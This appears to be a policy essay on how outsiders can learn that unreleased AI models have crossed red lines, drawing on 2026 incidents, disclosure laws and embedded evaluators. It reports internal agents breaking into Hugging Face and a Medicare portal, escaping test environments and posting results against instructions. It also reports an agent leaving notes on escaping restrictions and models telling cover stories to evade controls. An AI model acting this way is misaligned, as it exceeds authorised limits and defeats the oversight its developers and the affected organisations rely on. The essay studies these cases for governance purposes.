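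Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain presented this as a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. Rai reports that she also said OpenAI sets an especially high standard for models it releases to users. That standard benefits customers, but it also makes released models poor evidence of how the company's other models behave.

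The selection effect is weaker for capability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after placing it at the Critical level, because it judged the safeguards sufficient, so a dangerous ability doesn't always keep a model off the market. OpenAI also publicly explained why it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but people were expecting that model. If a company shelves a research model it never planned to sell, nobody outside the company will notice a missing launch.

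Launches could come to show much less about what models can do. In her report of 24 November, Mills describes a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI, and among other researchers, about whether to stop releasing new frontier models and keep them for internal use. Some want the companies to stop training new models altogether. One proposal, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, is to sell access through products for business, science and mathematics without offering the full model. A launch would then show outsiders how well a product does its job, but little about what else the model behind it could do.

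Mills's sources describe a debate rather than a decision. Some of them also fear that executives will put profit before safety by releasing models that these employees think should stay internal.

### Holding back or releasing early

Developers have reason to hold back a dangerous model. Doing so keeps it from criminals and gives defenders time to fix software. It also prevents rival developers from using the model to speed up their own research or training new models on its answers.

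*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from the AI Futures group, argues against delay by drawing on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about runaway AI progress. The post focuses on a model that automates AI research inside a company. Such a model could pass on its goals, or those of a few people who control it, to the more powerful model it helps build. By the time anyone considers releasing that successor, it may be too late to intervene. If the company delays release but continues development at full speed, the most dangerous step still happens and the public knows less about it.

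The author also expects early release to spread power more widely and help society understand what AI can do. Sharing a model with a few selected partners would bring only a small part of these benefits. The author recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. The author goes further in a footnote, suggesting that companies release models that can nearly automate AI research *before* using them for that research.

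The post tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training because the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe. It accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that helping rivals do AI research may be the biggest downside of releasing early. Someone who thinks the cyber risk was greater will reach a different conclusion.

Both sides can accept METR's premise that serious risks begin before release. Their disagreement matters for red lines because earlier release would make launches a better test of whether a line has been crossed, since delays would be shorter and fewer models would go unreleased. But releasing a model that has crossed a line on weapons would reveal the breach by giving everyone access to the forbidden ability, while an inspector could discover the breach without spreading that ability. Early release makes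 more sense for revealing models that are unusually good at research, where the main danger is that a few people have them in secret.

### How much silence should reassure

The chance that a breach becomes public depends on the kind of red line. If a breach can become public only through a launch, that chance equals the chance that the model launches multiplied by the chance that its launch exposes the breach. The next table applies the earlier formula for silence to illustrative figures, again with a starting suspicion of 20 per cent.

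| What the line limits | Model launches | Launch exposes breach | Breach becomes public | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capability that customers can test | 100% | 90% | 90% | 2.4% |
| Behaviour, with some models held back | 70% | 70% | About 50% | 11% |
| Use inside the company | 100% | 10% | 10% | 18% |

The first row favors launches because it assumes that customers can use the ability. Astra's default refusals show how a developer can prevent that. The last row shows that even if a company released every model it trains, outsiders could remain almost as suspicious as before.

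Waiting longer helps less than it may seem to, because successive quarters are not independent tests. If the company has decided never to release the model, that decision hides a breach in every quarter. An observer who treated four quarters with no sign of a breach as four separate tests, each with a 50 per cent chance of exposing one, would lower the estimated probability of a breach from 20 to 1.5 per cent, which is too far.

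### When late news is enough

A sceptic could answer that competition will solve most of this problem because it will lead developers to release their models eventually, even if late. Developers need revenue, rivals are close behind, and the known gaps between training and release are mostly a matter of months. Even *Beware delaying public deployment* predicts that race pressure will make it very hard to keep an extremely useful model off the market for ever.

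Competition forces a company to release something, but not every model it has. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals were still launching models, and it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. If competition did force companies to release every model, only the first column of chances in the table would change. Suspicion about behaviour would fall from 11 to 7 per cent. Suspicion about internal use would stay at 18 per cent, because every model in that row already launches.

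However, the sceptic is right about some lines. Whether it is safe to learn months later that a line was crossed depends on when the harm begins and whether anyone can still reverse it.

| What the line forbids | When harm can begin | What a regulator can do after a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a system that helps people build weapons | At launch | Order the company to withdraw it |
| Having a model with that ability | When the weights exist | Order better security or deletion, if nobody has stolen the weights |
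| Letting AI improve itself without human control | During internal use | Stop further work, but successors may already exist |
| Letting a model copy itself beyond human control | When the first copy escapes | Search for copies, perhaps without finding them all |

If a red line bans selling a model, the launch itself crosses it, so people learn of the breach almost as soon as it happens. Some harm may follow before a regulator acts. A company that runs the model on its own computers can cut off its customers in a day, but it can't take back weights it has published for anyone to download.

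Learning of a violation late can also be enough when the purpose of a red line is to punish those who cross it. The court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui more than a year after the twins' birth, and the sentence could still deter others. A fine for unapproved AI research might work the same way if investigators could later establish what had happened. They would need the company's internal records, since the product would not show who had approved what.

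Learning of a breach late is least useful when the red line concerns AI self-improvement. A regulator who found out six months afterwards could order the company to stop using the model that had done the development work. But by then the company might be running that model's successor and training another, and deleting the first model would not remove its contribution to either.

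## How unreleased models have come to light without their makers' choosing

A regulator may learn from others what a developer doesn't disclose. In 2026 the public learned about unreleased models from a magazine that had seen draft posts on an open website, a company that AI agents had attacked, a prime minister, and people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. If outsiders make such discoveries often enough, a developer can't count on keeping a breach secret, however much it would gain from doing so.

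The table counts from the earliest date available for each event. All dates are in 2026.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Delay | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leaves draft posts about Claude Mythos on an open website | Staff use of the model from 24 February | 26 March | 30 days | Fortune, with two security researchers |
| An unreleased OpenAI model posts its results publicly, against instructions | By about 11 May | 20 July | At least 10 weeks | OpenAI |
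| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part) | 5 days, 10 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| The same agents reach an account at another firm | Mid-July | 28 July | About 2 weeks | An executive of that firm |
| An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 23 September | 97 days | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic's models get into three organisations' systems | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic |

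In two of these cases, the developer itself made the disclosure, but only after its models had done something unintended outside the company.

### Draft posts on an open website

Anthropic stored a launch post for Claude Mythos and close to 3,000 other unpublished files where anyone could read them. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, found the material separately. Fortune alerted Anthropic on 26 March. The company closed off the files and blamed human error. When Fortune asked about the model, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing it with a small group of customers.

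In the leaked draft, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of the risks, which is relevant to a red line on cyberattacks. But the accidental leak only brought forward an announcement that the company was already planning. The draft had headings and a publication date, and Anthropic officially announced the model about two weeks later. A company would be unlikely to draft a launch post about a forbidden ability that it meant to hide.

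### Results that a model posted itself

In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the same model had posted results from another task on a public website, despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI had paused the model's internal use for a time because of this and other unwanted behaviour.

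Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* puts the disclosure at least ten weeks after the posting. OpenAI removed the post quickly, so it apparently knew about it when it celebrated the mathematical result in May. It didn't mention the model's misbehaviour then, which is a clear case of selective disclosure.

Outsiders had also seen the post. The task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and OpenAI lists six later record entries that cite the model's idea. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. So for more than two months, people were openly using the work of an unreleased model. They could judge from the post whether the idea was good, but only OpenAI could tell them that the model had gone against its instructions.

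### Hugging Face finds the attack first

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data sets for download. On 16 July, it told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure, and that the company did not know which model was responsible. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement.

Accounts differ slightly on when the attack began. Fortune (2026) gives 9 July in its 29 July timeline, while OpenAI's later technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day it concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.

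In its first public statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. According to Security Affairs, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had published its post, and that staff then found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI's staff may have found the evidence themselves after Hugging Face went public.

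Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had already seen agents behaving in unauthorised ways in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI runs many tests at once, which makes them hard for staff to monitor.

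The public learned about the model in stages. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was an internal-only research prototype that "was never intended for public release". OpenAI's technical report identified this prototype as the main driver of the attack. According to CyberScoop, only a few OpenAI staff had used it.

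OpenAI's prototype is the best evidence that a hidden model can come to light. Someone watching product launches would never have seen it, and OpenAI might never have mentioned it without the attack.

Even then, the developer decided much of what outsiders could examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse the attack independently, but only for 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported when the two groups published their findings. That period leaves out the two earlier warning signs and the days when OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

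An outsider revealed another affected firm. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that on 28 July Akshat Bubna, the chief technology officer of Modal Labs, told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had also reached the assets of one of his customers, and that he confirmed this to Axios. In an update the same day, OpenAI said that the agents had used accounts on four other services, which it did not name.

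### Breaches that nobody had noticed

Hugging Face caught its intruder within days. In two other cases, months passed before anyone realised what had happened, including the developers.

On 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Its email to Services Australia arrived on 10 September in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first read it about a day and a half later.

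Within the Australian government, it took another nine days after OpenAI's email for the prime minister's office to learn of the breach. Officials worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready. On 23 September, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in New York. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. He also said there was no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal Medicare information.

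OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to review records of its own cybersecurity tests, starting two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic had identified three cases by the next day, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The earliest case dated from April. According to an Associated Press report published by PBS, the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, and the models responsible were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

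Anthropic took about a day to find incidents that it had missed, in some cases for three months or more. The evidence was in its own records, but nobody had looked for it. An inspector with access to the same records could presumably have found the incidents in April.

### Ignorance and silence

Each delay has two parts: the time before the developer knew, and the time from then until the public knew.

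| Case | Before the developer knew | From then until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Results posted publicly | Apparently short | About 10 weeks or more |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | Up to 8 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's earliest incident | About 3 to 4 months | 6 days |

He Jiankui always knew what he had done, so his only delay was in disclosing it. AI developers can also be silent because they haven't yet discovered what there is to disclose. Rewards for openness and penalties for concealment can shorten the delay between discovery and disclosure, but they affect the delay before discovery only if they persuade companies to search their own records.

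Companies may disclose an incident faster when outsiders already know about it. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day, when the victim had already published an account and gone to law enforcement. It took about four weeks to send an email about the Medicare breach, which nobody in Australia had noticed. This fits the research on managers who disclose information to pre-empt a leak. But the Hugging Face attack was also far more serious, which gave OpenAI another reason to move faster. Anthropic is a counterexample, since it went public within a week even though at least two of the affected organisations knew nothing.

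### People who talk to reporters

Staff can reveal an unreleased model even when no accident has exposed it, and they may know things that no victim could. Three people told Reuters that one of OpenAI's agents had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's restrictions. OpenAI had not mentioned these notes in its posts of 20 and 21 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that in March the press also learned that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud, and what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff about it. The employees who spoke to Mills in November were another such source.

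These accounts are hard to use as evidence of a breach. Reporters rarely say which model a source means or when the events happened, because those details could identify the source. Engadget could not tell whether the agent that left the notes had anything to do with the attack on Hugging Face. "People familiar with the matter" may not be employees. Sources also choose what to pass on, much as companies do. Someone who wants the public to worry about a model will pick different facts from someone who wants to impress investors.

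A tip can still be useful if someone has the power to follow it up. Even from an undated story about notes to future versions, an inspector would know which logs to ask for. Without an inspector, the developer can decline to comment and the matter may end there.

### What leaves a trace

Some unreleased models leave traces outside the company, which weakens the argument that outsiders cannot rely on breaches coming to light. When a red line prohibits an *act*, such as attacking other people's computers, outsiders may learn of a breach from either the developer or the victim.

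The earlier formula can include this second chance. If *s* is again the chance that a violator stays silent, and outsiders discover the breach anyway with probability *r*, then the chance of hearing nothing after a breach is

*s* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose *s* is 0.9 and the starting suspicion is 20 per cent, as before. For an act with a victim who is likely to notice, *r* might be 0.8, and hearing nothing would lower the suspicion to about 4 per cent. For an ability that the developer keeps on its own machines, *r* might be 0.05, and the suspicion would only fall to 17.6 per cent. These values of *r* are invented, and the Medicare and Anthropic cases suggest that 0.8 may be too high even for acts with victims. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, could not say whose model had attacked it.

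All of the traces in the table came from something going wrong. Anthropic misconfigured a website, and the other cases began with models acting outside the limits their developers had set. A model can cross a red line on capability without any such accident. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can design a dangerous pathogen, and the model succeeds. If the model stays in its test environment, the only evidence is a result on the company's servers, and there is no victim who could report it publicly.

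Better containment therefore leaves the public with less evidence about unreleased models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and tightened the controls on its research systems. Those were sensible steps, and outsiders should want every developer to take them. But a year without public incidents could then mean that models have become safer or only that companies are containing them better.

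### Whether large companies can keep a secret

Someone who trusts in leaks could reply that a *major* breach would still come out. AI companies employ thousands of people and make mistakes, and reporters pursue them constantly. Five days after the Mythos story, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). Apple, Google and Nintendo have exposed unpublished material through similar mistakes, and AI tools make it easier for outsiders to find such files (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*). A company that can't keep its own launch post private may seem unlikely to keep secret a model that breaks an international rule.

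This argument is strong when many people know the secret. If *n* people know and each has a chance *p* of revealing it within a year, and they decide independently, the chance that it stays secret for the year is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 per cent, a secret shared by 500 people has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting the year, while one shared by 20 people has an 82 per cent chance. The number of people who know matters much more than the size of the company. Staff across Anthropic could use Mythos, but only a few people at OpenAI used the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

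People in a small group don't decide independently whether to disclose what they know. They may share a loyalty, a large stake in the company or a belief that their work is justified. He Jiankui's experiment stayed out of the news for well over a year, although about sixty outsiders knew about it or suspected it.

Nobody seems to have known for several weeks in the Medicare case and for about three months in Anthropic's, which would have made a leak impossible during those periods.

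Leaks have been good evidence that a model exists and that its makers think it is powerful. But to establish a breach, outsiders need the model's identity, the date, and proof that it did or could do the forbidden thing. In the Hugging Face case, they got most of this from a technical report that OpenAI published after the attack was public.

The argument from leaks is strongest for breaches that hurt someone outside the company or that many employees would recognise as wrong. It is weak when a small research team keeps its model well contained.

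### Why the missing cases can't be counted

The known incidents are not enough to estimate how many there have been in total, because the estimate depends on the fraction *f* that outsiders discover, and observers cannot work out *f* from the known cases. If outsiders know of six incidents, the best guess at the total is 6 ÷ *f*, which is about 7 if *f* is 90 per cent and 60 if it is 10 per cent.

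Anthropic's review is a better starting point for estimating how often incidents occur, because it includes the number of runs searched. The company found three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. But this rate covers only one company's cybersecurity tests and one kind of incident, in which a model got out of its test environment. It can't be usefully applied to the runs that OpenAI reviewed, because those also included training runs and other tests in which the models may have had no reason or opportunity to attack anything.

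Statisticians have a method for estimating what a search has missed, which biologists use to count fish in a lake. It compares two independent searches. If the first finds 10 cases, the second finds 8, and 4 of them are the same, then the second search has turned up 4 of the 10 cases already known, or 40 per cent. Its 8 cases are therefore probably about 40 per cent of the total:

10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 cases.

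Hugging Face's discovery led OpenAI to check its own logs, and OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to review its tests. If Hugging Face had missed the intruder, the Medicare and Anthropic cases might still be unknown. The cluster of incidents between April and July may therefore reflect when companies began to look, and how far back they looked, more than when models began to misbehave.

The method also assumes that every case has some chance of turning up in each search. Suppose that besides those 20 cases there are 80 models that have crossed a line on capability but have never left their test environments, and that both searches look only for attacks on outside systems. The estimate is still 20, although the true number is 100. Repeating the searches would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 100. To count the other 80, someone would have to test the models or read the developers'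 test results.

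## What developers must now tell outsiders about internal models

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report some facts about models they use only in-house, though New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. Anthropic has also voluntarily let outside evaluators into the company. To compare these arrangements, suppose that last month a developer found that its newest model could design a dangerous pathogen, an ability that a red line forbids. The developer's researchers use the model every day, it has never attacked anything outside the company, and nobody plans to sell it. Who learns of this, when and from whom, and may they tell the public?

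The laws deal with catastrophic risk, not red lines as such. The pathogen result matters under them only as a risk the developer must assess or an incident it must report.

### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Kwon and Casper compared the two laws as they stood in January 2026 and judged their provisions on internal use nearly identical. New York did not finalise its act until the spring, so some details may have changed.

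Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer must therefore publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, but not when its own staff start using one. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter, although California's text, as signed, lets a developer set another reasonable schedule.

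The quarterly summary is the first routine document that should include the pathogen result. If the developer got the result a month ago, there is a one-in-three chance that it has sent a summary since then. Otherwise the state could wait up to two more months.

Even then, officials would see only the developer's description of the risk. Kwon and Casper point out that both laws require summaries, not the underlying test data, and that neither gives the state a way to check the summaries. The developer could write that its models' biological abilities had increased and that its safeguards were adequate. Even if both statements were true, officials would not learn from them that the model had crossed a red line.

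Developers must review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively internally", but neither law defines extensive use. It could depend on how many people use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on its output. A developer with only a dozen researchers using the pathogen model might decide that the review is not yet due.

Developers must report incidents sooner, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's law defines a critical safety incident as actual harm from a catastrophic risk, a theft of weights or loss of control that injures someone, or certain kinds of deception by a model. A successful pathogen test probably doesn't count, because nobody has been hurt and the model did what its testers asked.

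Developers might, by contrast, have to report a breach of the Beijing line on deception. California's definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. That could cover the "cover stories" that employees described to Mills, if they met this standard.

In the California system, only employees can contradict the developer. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for concerns and send monthly updates on any investigation. The protections apply to staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A biologist who ran the pathogen test would probably qualify, but an engineer who only heard about it might not. As enacted, the law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities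 and managers who can act on them, but not to newspapers. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's act.

New York requires large developers to register with an office in its Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Officials will know which companies to question, although the register won't list their internal models. California has no register. But New York's act covers only models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so a company that keeps its model in San Francisco might have no obligations under it.

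The public would learn little from either state. Officials may share reports with other parts of government, and California's law provides for a yearly account of incidents, starting in 2027, that doesn't name the companies. Illinois's SB 315 is due to introduce audits from 2028. An audit could provide the independent check that the other two laws lack, if it covers unreleased models and the auditor is allowed to report what it finds.

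### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies when a company "places on the market" a general-purpose model or "puts into service" an AI system. The second phrase includes supplying a system "for own use", so Kwon and Casper think internal use in the EU probably counts. The provision on general-purpose models mentions only placing them on the market, but under Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, a company's model counts as placed on the market if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff normally use a model through tools and internal software, which would make it part of such a system.

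The developer in the test case might reply that it uses the model only for research, since the act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read this exemption narrowly, as covering models built for safety experiments, for example, but not work on the company's next product. Their reading is plausible but untested. It concerns internal use *in the EU*, so a company whose staff use the model only in California could also argue that the act doesn't apply.

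A Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the act. Developers who sign it agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They also write a detailed Model Report with test results, which would include the pathogen result. However, the Code ties that report to placing the model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's safety framework, a "high-level description" of its procedures.

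That expectation is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97. If internal use can count as placing a model on the market, developers could also have to submit the detailed report, and European regulators would then see more than California's do. Until a regulator or court decides this, a developer can argue that it doesn't have to submit the report.

Signatories must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, even if the model is never released. As in California, this duty probably does not cover a test that harmed nobody.

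### Models that change between reports

A released model usually has a version number and a launch date, so a regulator can ask what the developer knew on that date. An internal model may have neither. The developer can train it further on company code, connect it to new tools or split it into variants, and staff may come to rely on it without anyone deciding to deploy it.

The second gap that Kwon and Casper identify in the rules, after unclear scope, is that developers judge for themselves which changes to a model matter. Both American states let developers choose which changes are large enough to need a new disclosure between scheduled reports. Under the European Code, a developer must reassess a model when it has reason to believe that a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case, and the developer makes that judgement too. Small changes can add up even if no single one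 looks important. If each of 35 changes makes a model 2 per cent better at a task, the model becomes twice as good at it (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2).

The third gap Kwon and Casper identify is that regulators depend on the developer even to learn which models exist. Their example is a US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. They conclude that a company could run a powerful internal model undetected for years, unless an insider spoke or the company released it.

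Their claim that internal use generates no outside signals goes too far, since Hugging Face detected an attack by an unreleased OpenAI model and Fortune found Anthropic's draft posts. But their conclusion fits the test case well, because the model in that case has stayed contained. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols and results before a drug goes on sale.

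### What a useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues point out that the laws require reports on internal models but don't specify which facts the reports must include. They propose a list of disclosures in four categories. The last column applies their list to the test case.

| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose | Would it reveal the pathogen ability? |
|---|---|---|
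| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, benchmark scores, abilities that public models lack | Yes, if the developer reports the difference fully |
| Usage | Tasks, time spent working without human steering, share of training changes that an expert reviews | No |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, results of tests for misbehaviour | Perhaps indirectly |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, how the company responds to worrying behaviour | Perhaps indirectly |

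They would prioritise four items if a company won't disclose everything: which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. The last would be especially useful for a red line on AI self-improvement without human control.

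They recommend a separate report on internal models every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. A system card would be less work, but it comes out with a product, so it could omit internal use unrelated to that product.

Besides the risks from rivals and attackers, they concede practical drawbacks. Some benchmarks need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably. Companies would have to build an inventory of their internal models, though later reports should take less work. Frequent updates could encourage rushed or careless reporting. A company might also use a competitor's weaker safeguards, once public, as an excuse not to improve its own.

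The main limitation is that outsiders can't easily verify the answers. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that regulators could later use against them. That argument is persuasive if the truth is likely to come out, but a developer that has contained its model well and fears a large penalty might reasonably expect the truth to stay hidden.

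### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that promises external auditors or evaluators. The negotiations were difficult. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* recounts an October Reuters report that the two companies had wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

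Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover.

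If the developer in the test case were Anthropic, METR's staff could find the pathogen result in the company's own records, perhaps within days, and tell the public. None of the laws provides that combination of access, speed and public disclosure. Evaluators may also notice things the developer has missed. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

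But six people can look at only a fraction of what a large AI company does. Anthropic's own staff had overlooked incidents in its cybersecurity tests for months.

The specialists best placed to judge a pathogen result have fewer rights than METR. CNA describes three tiers of access at Anthropic, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but evaluators in its tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

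The evaluators are not fully independent either. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company, but Anthropic still chooses them. METR takes no payment for its work and relies on donations. However, it accepts free access and computing credit from the companies it evaluates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

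### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Before METR embedded staff at Anthropic, it began a separate investigation into how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It analysed internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed about 15 key staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

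Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's report because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had submitted about 100 pages, and the terms of this investigation let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has over the embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), reports that the missing material includes a detailed description of the data METR saw and the analysis of what might slow further progress. In a few cases, Anthropic had judged information too sensitive to show METR at all. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspects that the full version contains figures like OpenAI's perplexity scores, but Mowshowitz notes that Calvin has no inside information.

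Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and would have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders cannot tell how much each influenced the decision to redact.

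Some of the secrecy is probably because rivals would gain more from learning what makes Anthropic's research faster than from learning how its models misbehave. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier joint assessment of four companies, dealt with misbehavior, specifically whether internal models might act against their developers' wishes. It states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

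The redacted November report still contained facts that no launch had revealed. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report listed three recent unreleased models under codenames, with training runs that ended in July, August to September, and September to October. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double their earlier estimate for Claude Mythos 5, though such self-reports are unreliable.

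METR also had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore learn that Anthropic is withholding important evidence. Dye's 1985 explanation of why companies stay silent relied on outsiders not knowing whether a company had anything to disclose, and such a notice removes that uncertainty.

### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

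METR published a second document on the same day that comes closer to the test case. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. The threshold is a stated limit that outsiders could not check for themselves, though it isn't a red line, because the company may cross it and carry on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public learned of this 113 days after 15 July.

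*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic's public risk report differed from a private version, which METR could compare with it. According to the public report, AI had sped up Anthropic's work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

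Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out its uncertainty about that estimate. A California official who reads a developer's quarterly summary has no private version to compare it with, so a similar omission would be very hard to spot.

METR had already criticised Anthropic publicly in May, when it wrote that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026). These reviews are some evidence that METR hasn't been lenient with Anthropic, even though it needs the company's cooperation.

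Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. Members could then read the full report without the company's consent.

### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so the company now has duties to investors as well. Companies listed in the United States must file periodic reports, describe the main risks to their business and promptly report certain events, but they need not announce every important fact as soon as they learn it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, but that a half-truth can.

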